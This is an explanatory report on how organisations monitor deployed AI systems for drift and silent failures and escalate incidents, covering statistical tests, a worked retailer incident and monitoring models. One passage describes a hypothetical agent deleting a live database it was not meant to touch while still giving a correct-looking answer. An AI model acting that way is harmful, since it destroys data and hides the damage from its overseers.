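# How Organisations Detect, Escalate and Contain Failures of AI Systems in Production

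## How deployed AI fails, and the three layers of response

A deployed system is an AI model together with the prompts, data, tools and software through which people use it. Examples include a bank's fraud detector and the chat assistant on a shop's website. These systems can fail long after launch, even while every server appears to be running normally. Organisations guard against this with automated checks that flag unusual behaviour, named people who must act on the flags, and written procedures for what to do.

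Often one organisation, the provider, supplies a model or AI system and another, the deployer, puts it to use. The deployer usually answers to the customers, even when it can see little of what the provider changes.

### Why ordinary checks miss wrong answers

Conventional software monitoring measures whether a service responds, how fast, and how often it returns an error. That works well for programs that crash when they break, but an AI model can give a wrong answer without crashing. A classifier produces a score for almost any input, and a language model produces fluent text whether or not the facts behind it are current. The model runs the same steps in the same time as it would for a correct answer, and the server reports success. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes machine-learning systems as failing through wrong decisions, without crashes or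 error logs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, adds that fairness, relevance and safety can all decline while a system stays available and returns valid responses.

Sometimes an AI system fails even though no single part is at fault. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a repair procedure that has been replaced. The language model presents the old procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though the search found a real document and the model passed on its contents.

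It is hard to say how many failures stay silent in this way. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The figure is rough because Bajaj assigned the labels alone, with a second person checking the type of failure in 20 cases, and because the paper wrongly counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one production agent system, reports that people found about 70% of its silent failures by reading the output. Its sample excluded failures that tests had already caught.

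### What goes wrong

Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, written P(x). For example, a hospital buys new scanners that produce brighter images than those in the training data, and the model's readings get worse even though the disease itself has not changed.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer, written P(y | x). Suppose a fraud model has learned that small purchases at petrol stations are harmless, and thieves then start using them to test stolen cards. The transactions can look just as they did last year even though the correct label has changed, so the bank may have to wait for cardholders' complaints before it can measure the damage.

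A broken data pipeline can look like data drift. If a payroll company switches from reporting incomes in pounds to reporting them in pence, a credit model receives income figures that are a hundred times too high. The borrowers have not changed, and retraining the model on the new figures would build the error into it.

Deployers also cause failures when they edit a prompt or setting. For example, a seemingly harmless instruction to keep answers under fifty words can cause a pharmacy's assistant to leave out the safety warning it used to put at the end.

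Failures also occur in the serving layer, the software that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a fault they found while stress-testing a gateway, a program that routes requests to several providers' models. Two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the result back, and the second write erased the first. The model therefore received conversations with turns missing, while every request returned a success code. They noticed only because a separate test of conversational consistency showed drops they could not explain. They call such faults silent, and those that trigger errors or crashes loud. Their catalogue explains the mechanism, but with only five entries, two of them silent, it is too small to show how common such faults are.

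A provider can also change the model behind a service without telling its customers. The deployer has changed nothing and its error rate stays flat, but answers arrive in a new format that a downstream program misreads. According to Bajaj, this kind of change takes between a day and several weeks to notice.

Agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. An agent that is told to clear out old test records and has access to two similarly named databases may delete the live one. Pan and colleagues trace unsafe actions to ambiguous instructions, excess permissions, mistaken targets and the lack of any way to undo a step. Reading the agent's final message is not enough to catch these actions because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, an agent can take an unsafe action and still give a correct answer.

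Many of these causes look alike from the outside. A customer who gets a wrong answer cannot tell whether an outdated document or an unannounced model update caused it, and at first the deployer cannot either.

### Attacks, misuse and malfunction

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories of AI incident. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI itself and threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its information, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

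The second category covers deliberate misuse, such as criminals using a model to help build a weapon, and malfunction, such as invented facts, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and operational failures in critical infrastructure. NIST planned to update cybersecurity practice for attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The division is still a proposal, and NIST said the workshop's results would inform future guidelines.

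From here on, the main subject is malfunction, which accounts for much of the historical record. According to Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate the spread of chat assistants and agents, so the share may well differ now. It can also be hard to tell a malfunction from an attack in the first hour of a response, when corrupted data might come from an intruder or a broken pipeline.

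### One failure, from first bad answer to repair

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service assistant on its website, built on a provider's language model. The retailer supplies the prompt and a search index, a copy of its policy documents that the assistant uses to answer questions. A program refreshes the index every night. One Sunday afternoon the retailer edits the documents to shorten its returns period from 60 days to 30, effective at 9:00 on Monday. That night the refresh program fails without an error message, so the index keeps the old version. At 9:04 on Monday a customer asks about returns, and the assistant answers "60 days".

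The assistant handles about 300 conversations an hour, and 30 of them concern returns. All 30 customers get the old figure within two seconds, so the dashboard for crashes and delays shows no problem.

The retailer also has a monitor, an automated check on a deployed system that can raise an alert, which is a message that something needs attention. This one is a monitoring model, meaning that it is itself a trained model. Every hour, this second language model compares 100 recent answers with the policy page on the public website. It normally marks one or two as contradictions. At 10:00 it marks eleven, which is above the limit of five, so the engineer on duty receives an alert.

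The engineer reads the eleven conversations, finds the same wrong figure in ten of them, and at 10:15 phones the head of customer support. This call is an escalation, which means passing an alert to someone with more authority or expertise. The head of support is the assistant's owner, the named person accountable for the system and its failures. She declares an incident, which is an event serious enough to need a coordinated response. She then appoints the engineer as incident commander, the person who directs that response.

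They open the playbook, a set of written steps for responding to one kind of incident, in this case wrong policy answers. The first step is to send every question on the affected subject to human staff. The engineer changes the setting to do this at 10:30, by which time about 45 customers have received the wrong figure. This step is containment, which stops further harm before the cause is known or repaired.

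The team starts looking for the cause only now. The prompt has not changed since Friday, so a rollback (returning to an earlier version of a model, prompt or configuration) would not help. The engineer checks the date on the index and finds that the refresh failed. By 13:00 the team has rebuilt the index and tested the assistant with fifty returns questions, and the owner lets it handle returns questions again. Staff write to the 45 customers. The retailer adds a monitor for the age of the index, which would have caught the fault before the shop opened.

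If customers had instead gradually begun asking about a product range that the assistant handled badly, the team would have used a different document, the drift procedure. It lists the steps for investigating gradual changes like this one and deciding whether to change the model.

### What happens when a layer is missing

Without the monitor, the error goes unnoticed on Monday because nobody complains about a generous returns period. Complaints start when the warehouse refuses goods from customers who thought they still had time to return them. If it takes two weeks for someone to spot the pattern, and the assistant answers returns questions for ten hours a day, about 4,200 customers get the wrong answer, compared with 45 with the monitor. Many organisations run this risk. In the survey *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), 23% of participants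 said they did not monitor their production systems, and about 10% of all participants had encountered problems in operation while not monitoring.

Without an owner, the alert still arrives at 10:00, but the engineer who reads it has no authority to redirect questions away from the assistant and does not know who does. The support staff think of the assistant as an engineering product, the engineers think its answers are a support matter, and the message goes unanswered in a shared channel. Naveed and colleagues conclude that monitoring depends on clearly assigned responsibilities and escalation procedures as well as on accurate detection. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed with Swedish agencies and companies, likewise gives operational duties to business owners, domain experts and legal officers alongside the technical team.

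If the playbook is missing instead, the owner knows by 10:15 but has to invent a response. Someone proposes undoing last week's change to the prompt, which takes an hour and fixes nothing. Someone else wants to switch off the whole assistant, which would send 300 conversations an hour to the support desk. Nobody remembers that returns questions have their own setting.

Bajaj lists the same gaps as types of operational failure: no alert for a problem, no runbook (playbook) for a known problem, and an alert that reaches the wrong team or no team. The evidence for this part of the list is thin. All six examples are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company cases, because no public incident of this type was documented well enough to include.

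### Where the layers come from

Statistical monitoring began in factories. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell system, found that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from its average could make the output more variable. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, the company gave the problem to Walter Shewhart, who devised the control chart in 1924. The chart plots measurements over time against an upper and a lower limit. The operator should look for a cause if a point falls outside the limits or the points show a trend, and otherwise leave the process alone. The motive was largely economic, according to a guide from Oregon State University, because chasing false alarms wastes time and resources.

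This approach, statistical process control, also works for AI if applied with care. Pan and colleagues warn that simple versions assume the order of observations does not matter. In a live stream it does, because one request often depends on the one before.

Banking contributed guidance on accountability. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two US bank regulators, issued guidance on the risks of relying on quantitative models, and a third regulator adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance treats naming the individuals responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring, as sound practice. It also covers model inventories, procedures for responding to problems, and continued checks on models bought from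 vendors.

The guidance is not binding, though, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not its chat assistant, although the agencies still expect the bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

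The practice of keeping an engineer on call comes from software operations. The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE) describes how system administrators used to run services and deal with events as they occurred. Google made running a service an engineering job, with defined duties that include monitoring, emergency response and change management (Sloss, 2017, *Tenets of SRE*). Playbooks belong to the same tradition. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* records Google's observation that teams with playbooks repaired faults about three times faster than teams that improvised.

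That gain applies to the time after someone knows about a fault. For the silent failures in *When Errors Become Narratives*, detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

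## Measuring drift in inputs, outputs and accuracy

A monitor can measure a model's inputs, its outputs and whether those outputs were right. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but the correct answer can take a year to arrive, so much of drift monitoring uses a quick measurement in place of a slow one. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, a bank that predicts whether a borrower will miss three payments in twelve months cannot score the prediction until the twelve months are up. Meanwhile, it checks whether today's applicants still resemble the customers in the data used to build the model.

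### Comparing two samples

The simplest monitors compare a recent batch of data with a reference batch, usually from the time of development. Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts a variable such as income into bins and works out the share of customers in each bin at development (q) and now (p). Then:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

A bin adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose a bank chose four income bins that each held 25% of customers, and this month's applicants split 40, 30, 20 and 10% across them.

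| Income bin | Then (q) | Now (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The total is about 0.23. The lowest and highest bins both moved by 15 points, but the highest contributes almost twice as much because it lost more than half its share.

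By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The bank in the example would record a small change, even though its share of high earners has fallen by more than half. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace these cut-offs to Lewis, a writer on credit scoring, and say that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

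The main problem is that the cut-offs stay the same regardless of how many customers and bins there are. In a stable population, chance alone raises the PSI above zero, on average by roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of customers in the new batch. With ten equal bins and 100 customers, this average is 0.09, and more than a third of stable batches would exceed the 0.1 cut-off. With 10,000 customers it is 0.0009, so a PSI fifty times this average would still count as no change. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one batch and occupied in the other.

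Du Pisanie and colleagues describe an alternative to the fixed cut-off. The analyst simulates thousands of batches of the right size from the old proportions, calculates the PSI of each, and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This accounts for chance variation but does not show whether a real change is big enough to matter.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples without grouping their values into bins. For every value x, it calculates the share of each sample at or below x, and its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. It suits a single variable with a natural order, such as age, but is awkward for unordered categories, such as application channel (phone, online or branch).

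Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many variables at once, including the long lists of numbers that represent images or text inside a model. It needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two items are:

MMD² = average k within the old sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between the samples

If the data has not changed, old items are about as similar to new items as to each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To set a threshold, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the old and new items together, splits them into two groups and recalculates MMD. MMD can detect a change in how variables combine, which separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests on each variable would miss. However, the score depends on the choice of kernel, the function that measures similarity, and a high score does not show which variable changed.

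### Too many tests and too much data

A team that runs a KS test on each of 200 features every day, at the usual 5% level, should expect ten false alarms a day when nothing has drifted (200 × 0.05). If the features are related, the false alarms come in clumps, which makes them look more convincing. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at the 0.025% level, and the team gets about one false alarm every twenty days. However, a real change in a single feature has to be much larger, or last longer, before the test detects it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) instead points to procedures that limit the proportion of alerts that are false and keep working as new tests arrive.

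In a simulation, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*) monitored 22 input features with a divergence measure and a fixed, uncorrected alert threshold. At least one feature crossed the threshold at 14 of 21 checks, although the researchers had not changed the input distribution. The alerts also did not track the size of the fault introduced elsewhere.

Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test flags statistically significant differences that are too small to matter in practice. With n observations on each side, the KS test at the 5% level flags any gap above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n). With a million observations on each side, that threshold is 0.0019, so the test would flag a change in the share of customers under 30 from 20.0% to 20.2%. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar case with 100,000 customers, in which the share of men rises from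 50% to 50.5%. Treating the old share as exact, they get a p-value of 0.15%, which would normally count as strong evidence of drift, although few bankers would rebuild a model over so small a change.

They suggest also measuring the size of the change. One measure, the overlap, adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. It is 99.5% in the example with men and women and 80% in the income example above. A manager can understand these figures without knowing about p-values. It makes sense to decide first how large a change would matter, and to use the significance test only to rule out chance.

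### Watching a stream

Batch tests leave the team to decide how often to compare. Stream methods update with each new observation. The control chart is the oldest of them, but in its basic form it judges each point separately, and a small lasting rise can stay inside the limits for weeks. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess instead:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's measurement, μ the normal level, and k an allowance for harmless variation. The monitor raises an alert when S passes a threshold h. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of cases wrong, k is one percentage point and h is eight points. If the error rate rises to 8%, S grows by two points a day and passes the threshold on the fifth day. Lowering h to four points brings the alert forward to the third day, but two days at 8.5% by chance would then also trigger an alert. Every stream method has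 a similar trade-off between false alarms and delay.

The Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, compares each value with the running average so far, which is useful when nobody knows the normal level in advance. A very slow decline is harder to detect because it lowers the average too.

The drift detection method (DDM) tracks a classifier's error rate p over the t cases since the last reset, along with the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores the values of p and s from the point at which p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and declares drift at three times the stored s. If the stored error rate is 5% over 1,000 cases, the stored s is about 0.7 percentage points, so DDM issues a warning when p + s reaches 6.4% and declares drift at 7.1%. DDM needs the correct answer for each case, and it reacts slowly to gradual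 decline after a long period with few errors because those earlier cases still count in the average.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries the possible ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it discards the older part. In its basic form, the limit is √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n is the length of the window, δ sets the tolerance for false alarms, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts of length n₀ and n₁. With δ at 0.002 and the window split in half, the averages have to differ by about 12 percentage points for 2,000 outcomes, or about four for 20,000. Practical versions use a tighter limit, but detecting small changes still takes a lot of data.

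The right method depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Pan and colleagues make this point about drift tests in general, and suggest building a well-calibrated score before applying a sequential test to it. A false alarm that takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time is acceptable if it means catching drift in a medical model a week sooner, but not if each alarm takes the model out of service.

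### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone chooses a sample size, collects the data and tests it once. A dashboard that reruns the test every hour gives random noise another chance to cross the threshold each time. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a fixed-sample test applied repeatedly to an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable.

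Rerunning a z-test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives is a common way to monitor a language model that grades another model's answers, but it often raises false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that, across two datasets, the test did so on 75% and 67% of streams in which nothing had changed. Some of its apparent detections were also false alarms, since in 16 of 60 runs on one dataset the alarm came before Li had introduced the change.

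Newer tests avoid this. Many are based on the idea of a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting that the model has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If the model has not got worse, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. A monitor that raises an alert at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. Statisticians call this running wealth an e-process and the guarantee anytime-valid.

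On Li's streams, a test of this kind raised false alarms in about 3% of runs. It also detected a real but subtle change, a switch from one version of the grading model to another, in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, typically after about 500 items. A Page–Hinkley test that Li had calibrated on 60 drift-free streams also raised few false alarms, but it detected the same change in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

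Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) applied this way of thinking to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They wanted an alarm only when the model had become meaningfully worse, so their test works on its average loss (for instance, its error rate) and leaves the inputs aside. It has four steps:

1. Measure the error on a labelled sample from before launch, and calculate an upper bound on the true figure.
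2. Choose a tolerance, the extra error that the organisation is willing to accept.
3. As labelled cases come in from production, keep updating a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began. This bound has to hold at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points in the first step. A model with 10% error before launch would have an upper bound of 12.5% on that error. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm would come once the production error was reliably above 17.5%. The chance of a false alarm over the life of the monitor is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. This guarantee holds even if the data drift gradually, and requires no assumption about the kind of drift.

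A test that uses the average error since monitoring began is slow to detect a later rise. If a model runs for 300 days at 10% error and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 300 days to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any test detects a rise. This speeds up detection but no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ.

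### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A real change in inputs can leave accuracy unchanged. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on the whole population for marketing purposes. Everyone's file now shows one more enquiry, so a model that treats recent enquiries as a sign of risk rates everyone as riskier, although nobody has become less likely to repay. The PSI of that variable jumps, and the remedy is to correct the variable. In other cases, nothing needs correcting. If a model separates two groups cleanly, their proportions can change a lot without causing many errors.

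People also can't easily judge by eye which changes to inputs will harm a model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50, with an alarm meant to trigger if the error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger the alarm. Shifting them sideways did, although that is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a person. In a similar test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

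The reverse case, in which accuracy falls but the inputs look the same, is worse because input monitors can't detect it. Lafrance and colleagues simulated this using a survey of mental health among technology workers. Their classifier predicted whether someone had sought treatment, and relied heavily on how much the condition interfered with the person's work. They weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 small steps, without changing how common either answer was among the inputs. The classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Neither KS tests on the most important features nor a monitor for unusual combinations of features detected the change.

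Lafrance and colleagues designed the fault to leave the inputs unchanged, so the input charts predictably showed no drift, and the experiment cannot show how often such faults occur. It does show that a model can fail while its input charts look normal. This is concept drift, as in the petrol-station fraud example, and detecting it requires correct answers to compare with the model's outputs.

### When correct answers come late

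The same simulation shows how late labels delay detection. Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 cases a day, which made each step about 1.7 days long, and set an alarm for a drop in precision of more than five percentage points. With instant labels, the alarm came at step 6, around day 10. With labels a week late, it came at step 10, around day 17. With labels a month late, it never came within the 33 or so days of the simulation, because by the end the team would have received labels only for cases from the first few days. No statistical refinement can make up for the missing labels, so the team needs earlier labels or a substitute for them.

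One substitute for labels is a second model that predicts where the first will go wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train such an error estimator on old labelled data and use it to flag production cases that are likely to have high errors. They then apply a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to the proportion of flagged cases. The estimator's predictions can be inaccurate, since it only has to rank high-error cases above low-error ones. In tests on four tabular datasets with thousands of artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Applying the original test directly to the predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false.

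The results were weaker on real differences. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data from individual states, then monitored them on data from other states and later years. The method caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, but with about 2% false alarms, an alarm was nearly always worth attention.

The guarantee also requires that the estimator does not start marking more good cases as bad in production, which nobody can check without labels. Because the estimator uses only inputs, it cannot detect pure concept drift, in which the correct outputs change but the inputs look the same. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that monitors disagreement between models instead, but its guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data change.

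A small number of true labels largely solves this problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic labels from another model for most cases and true labels to correct that model's bias. For example, the synthetic labels might give an error rate of 12% across 1,500 answers. On 100 further answers checked by people, the synthetic labels might give 11% and the true labels 15%. The corrected estimate is then 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. On average, the correction removes the bias however bad the labelling model is, but a bad model makes the estimate noisier and the alarm slower.

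Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and fifteen unlabelled cases per time step. In an image task, the error rate passed the allowed limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only true labels raised it at about step 800. A method without any true labels never raised it. For a language model answering exam-style questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and step 530 without them. The synthetic labels therefore saved a modest 30 to 40 steps, but the alarms still came about 160 to 220 steps after the limit was passed. The experiments also allowed a fairly generous 25% chance of a false alarm. A team that needs to know sooner would probably do better to pay for more true labels.

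### Experiments on medical images

Drift tests that work without labels are useful to hospitals because labelling may take up a radiologist's time. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) was an early test of such methods on images. The researchers applied artificial changes of various sizes to standard image collections and compared ways of condensing each image before running a two-sample test. Using the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall. This is convenient because a deployed classifier produces those outputs anyway.

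Real changes in data are harder to study than artificial ones, but the COVID-19 pandemic provided an example. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) used a classifier for 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after the disease appeared. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of chest X-ray monitoring, their results show that drift signals from the images and from the model's outputs do not always track overall performance. When the signals disagree, a hospital has to work out what changed before deciding how to respond.

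Other work is more optimistic. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation with 186,266 retinal images from 44,135 patients, concludes that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts. It still recommends testing them on past shifts in a real deployed product before relying on them live. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) cover repair as well as detection in clinical AI.

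The digital-health paper suggests a sensible sequence for cases like these, which is to test first whether the data has shifted and, if it has, whether performance has fallen. This reduces labelling, since staff only need to check answers after the first test raises an alarm. But it would miss the fault in Lafrance and colleagues' simulation, where the first test never raises one. Checking a small random sample of cases, whether or not anything looks wrong, would cover that gap.

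### Changes in language-model services

A deployer that rents a language model also has to watch for unannounced changes to the model. It can do this by sending the same requests repeatedly and comparing the responses. Because the requests stay the same, any difference comes from the service rather than from a change in what customers ask.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a very simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

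D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome for request x: the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person, or authorises an action. If 30 of 1,000 fixed requests switch from one type to another, D is 0.03, and the team has 30 cases to read, some of which may be improvements. D does not detect changes in the content of an answer if the system still answers, so *RADE* also scores correctness separately.

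Subtler changes can show up in the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), which some services reveal. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested only one token to keep the cost low. The researchers compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24, then judged the difference against the recent average and spread of such differences.

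The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services, and none in the other 160. Surprisingly, 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay fixed. The researchers had no way to confirm what had happened. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

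Many services do not reveal probabilities, so other methods work from the text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the default hypothesis that the model has not changed, and aims to keep the number of paid requests low. The changes it covers include further training, compression to save computing power, and edits to the provider's hidden instructions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that sends the same set of ordinary prompts to every service. It accumulates evidence with the betting method described above, so it can run continuously. Repeating a full set of performance tests would reveal more about what had changed, but it costs too much to do often across many models.

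All of these methods detect change, which is not necessarily a fault. They would also have missed the retailer's outdated returns answer, because the assistant was giving the same reply to the same questions as the week before.

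## Models that check another model's behaviour

The retailer's monitor caught the outdated returns answer because it compared the assistant's answers with the actual policy. A person could do this for a few hundred conversations, but not for a million a day. Organisations therefore use monitoring models, which differ in the inputs they receive and the faults they can detect.

### Anomaly detectors

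An anomaly detector learns how measurements usually vary during normal operation and raises an alert when a new value doesn't fit. Unlike a simple comparison of two batches, it can learn regular patterns, such as traffic dropping at weekends.

*AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, LinkedIn's system. It collects daily statistics on each model's inputs and output scores, such as the average of an input feature and the share of cases in which it is missing. For each statistic, a small neural network uses the previous 14 or 28 days to forecast today's value and a range that should contain 95% of values. The forecast ignores the latest three days so that a fault already under way does not distort it. A second stage, trained on examples that LinkedIn's engineers labelled, then estimates the probability that the difference between the forecast and the actual value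 is a real anomaly. The system flags a value only if it is outside the range and this probability is at least 20%.

LinkedIn tested AlerTiger on more than 1,000 models, and only 0.14% of days were abnormal. AlerTiger caught all 18 known problems, and 47% of its alerts were right. Prophet, a standard forecasting program, also caught all 18, and 44% of its alerts were right, but it took 14 hours to run compared with AlerTiger's 35 minutes. The 18 problems were only those that the models' owners had noticed or fixed, so a fault that nobody found would not count as a miss.

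In production, AlerTiger flagged a change in nine features of one model after a redesigned user interface altered the tracking data. The team retrained the model and business results improved. But the system needs two weeks of history, so it can't monitor a new model right away. Its filters can also drop anomalies that last only a day or that affect a model with less than 3% of a product's traffic. Because it works from daily summaries, it can't detect wrong answers that leave those summaries unchanged.

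*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* describes a 2026 system that applies the same approach to hardware. It predicts failures of GPUs, the processors that run AI models, from their operating data. In one month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, it raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. The developers set the alert threshold to keep false alarms low. The total number of failures is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the system missed.

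### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier takes a request, an answer or both, and produces a score for a category such as medical advice or help with a cyberattack. If the score passes a threshold, the service can block the answer or send it for review. Checking the request and answer together helps, because "yes, double the dose" may be sensible or dangerous depending on the question. Classifiers often need little enough computing power to check all traffic, but they detect only the categories they were built for, so one built to detect dangerous chemistry would miss an answer that gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a product.

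The classifiers that need the least computation are probes, small models that use the internal values a language model has already computed while processing a request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

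Most published measurements of these classifiers concern misuse rather than malfunction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, also missed 8.6% and wrongly flagged 0.3%, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Both wrongly flagged more of the harmless security questions that resemble attacks, 6.7% for the probe and 14.1% for Flash.

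Error rates like these can vary widely with the kind of traffic. Another of the probes wrongly flagged 1.1% of short ordinary requests but 82% of extremely long ones. Deployers therefore have to measure a classifier's error rates on their own traffic, and again when that traffic changes.

### Language models that grade answers

A grader is a language model that takes in a question, an answer and a rubric (a list of criteria), often with reference documents. It returns a score or a verdict, usually with a written reason. A grader is more flexible than a classifier because a team can add a criterion by writing a sentence, but it is slower and more expensive, so many teams grade only a sample of answers.

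The accuracy of these checks varies a lot between tasks. Researchers often report it as kappa, a measure of agreement with people that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. At the high end, *CheckerBench* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to assess AI-written programs that search code for bugs. The model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 93% of 600 judgements, a kappa of 0.85. At the low end, *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. Kappa was 0.40 for whether answers stuck to the source documents and 0.14 for whether they were correct. The model also scored correctness higher than people did, with an average of 1.44 out of 2 compared with their 1.24.

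In other cases the grader is too strict. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which marked answers to legal questions, agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It passed only about 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones. That might be fine for comparing two models in a laboratory, but in a live service where nearly all answers are right, it would send reviewers a large number of false flags.

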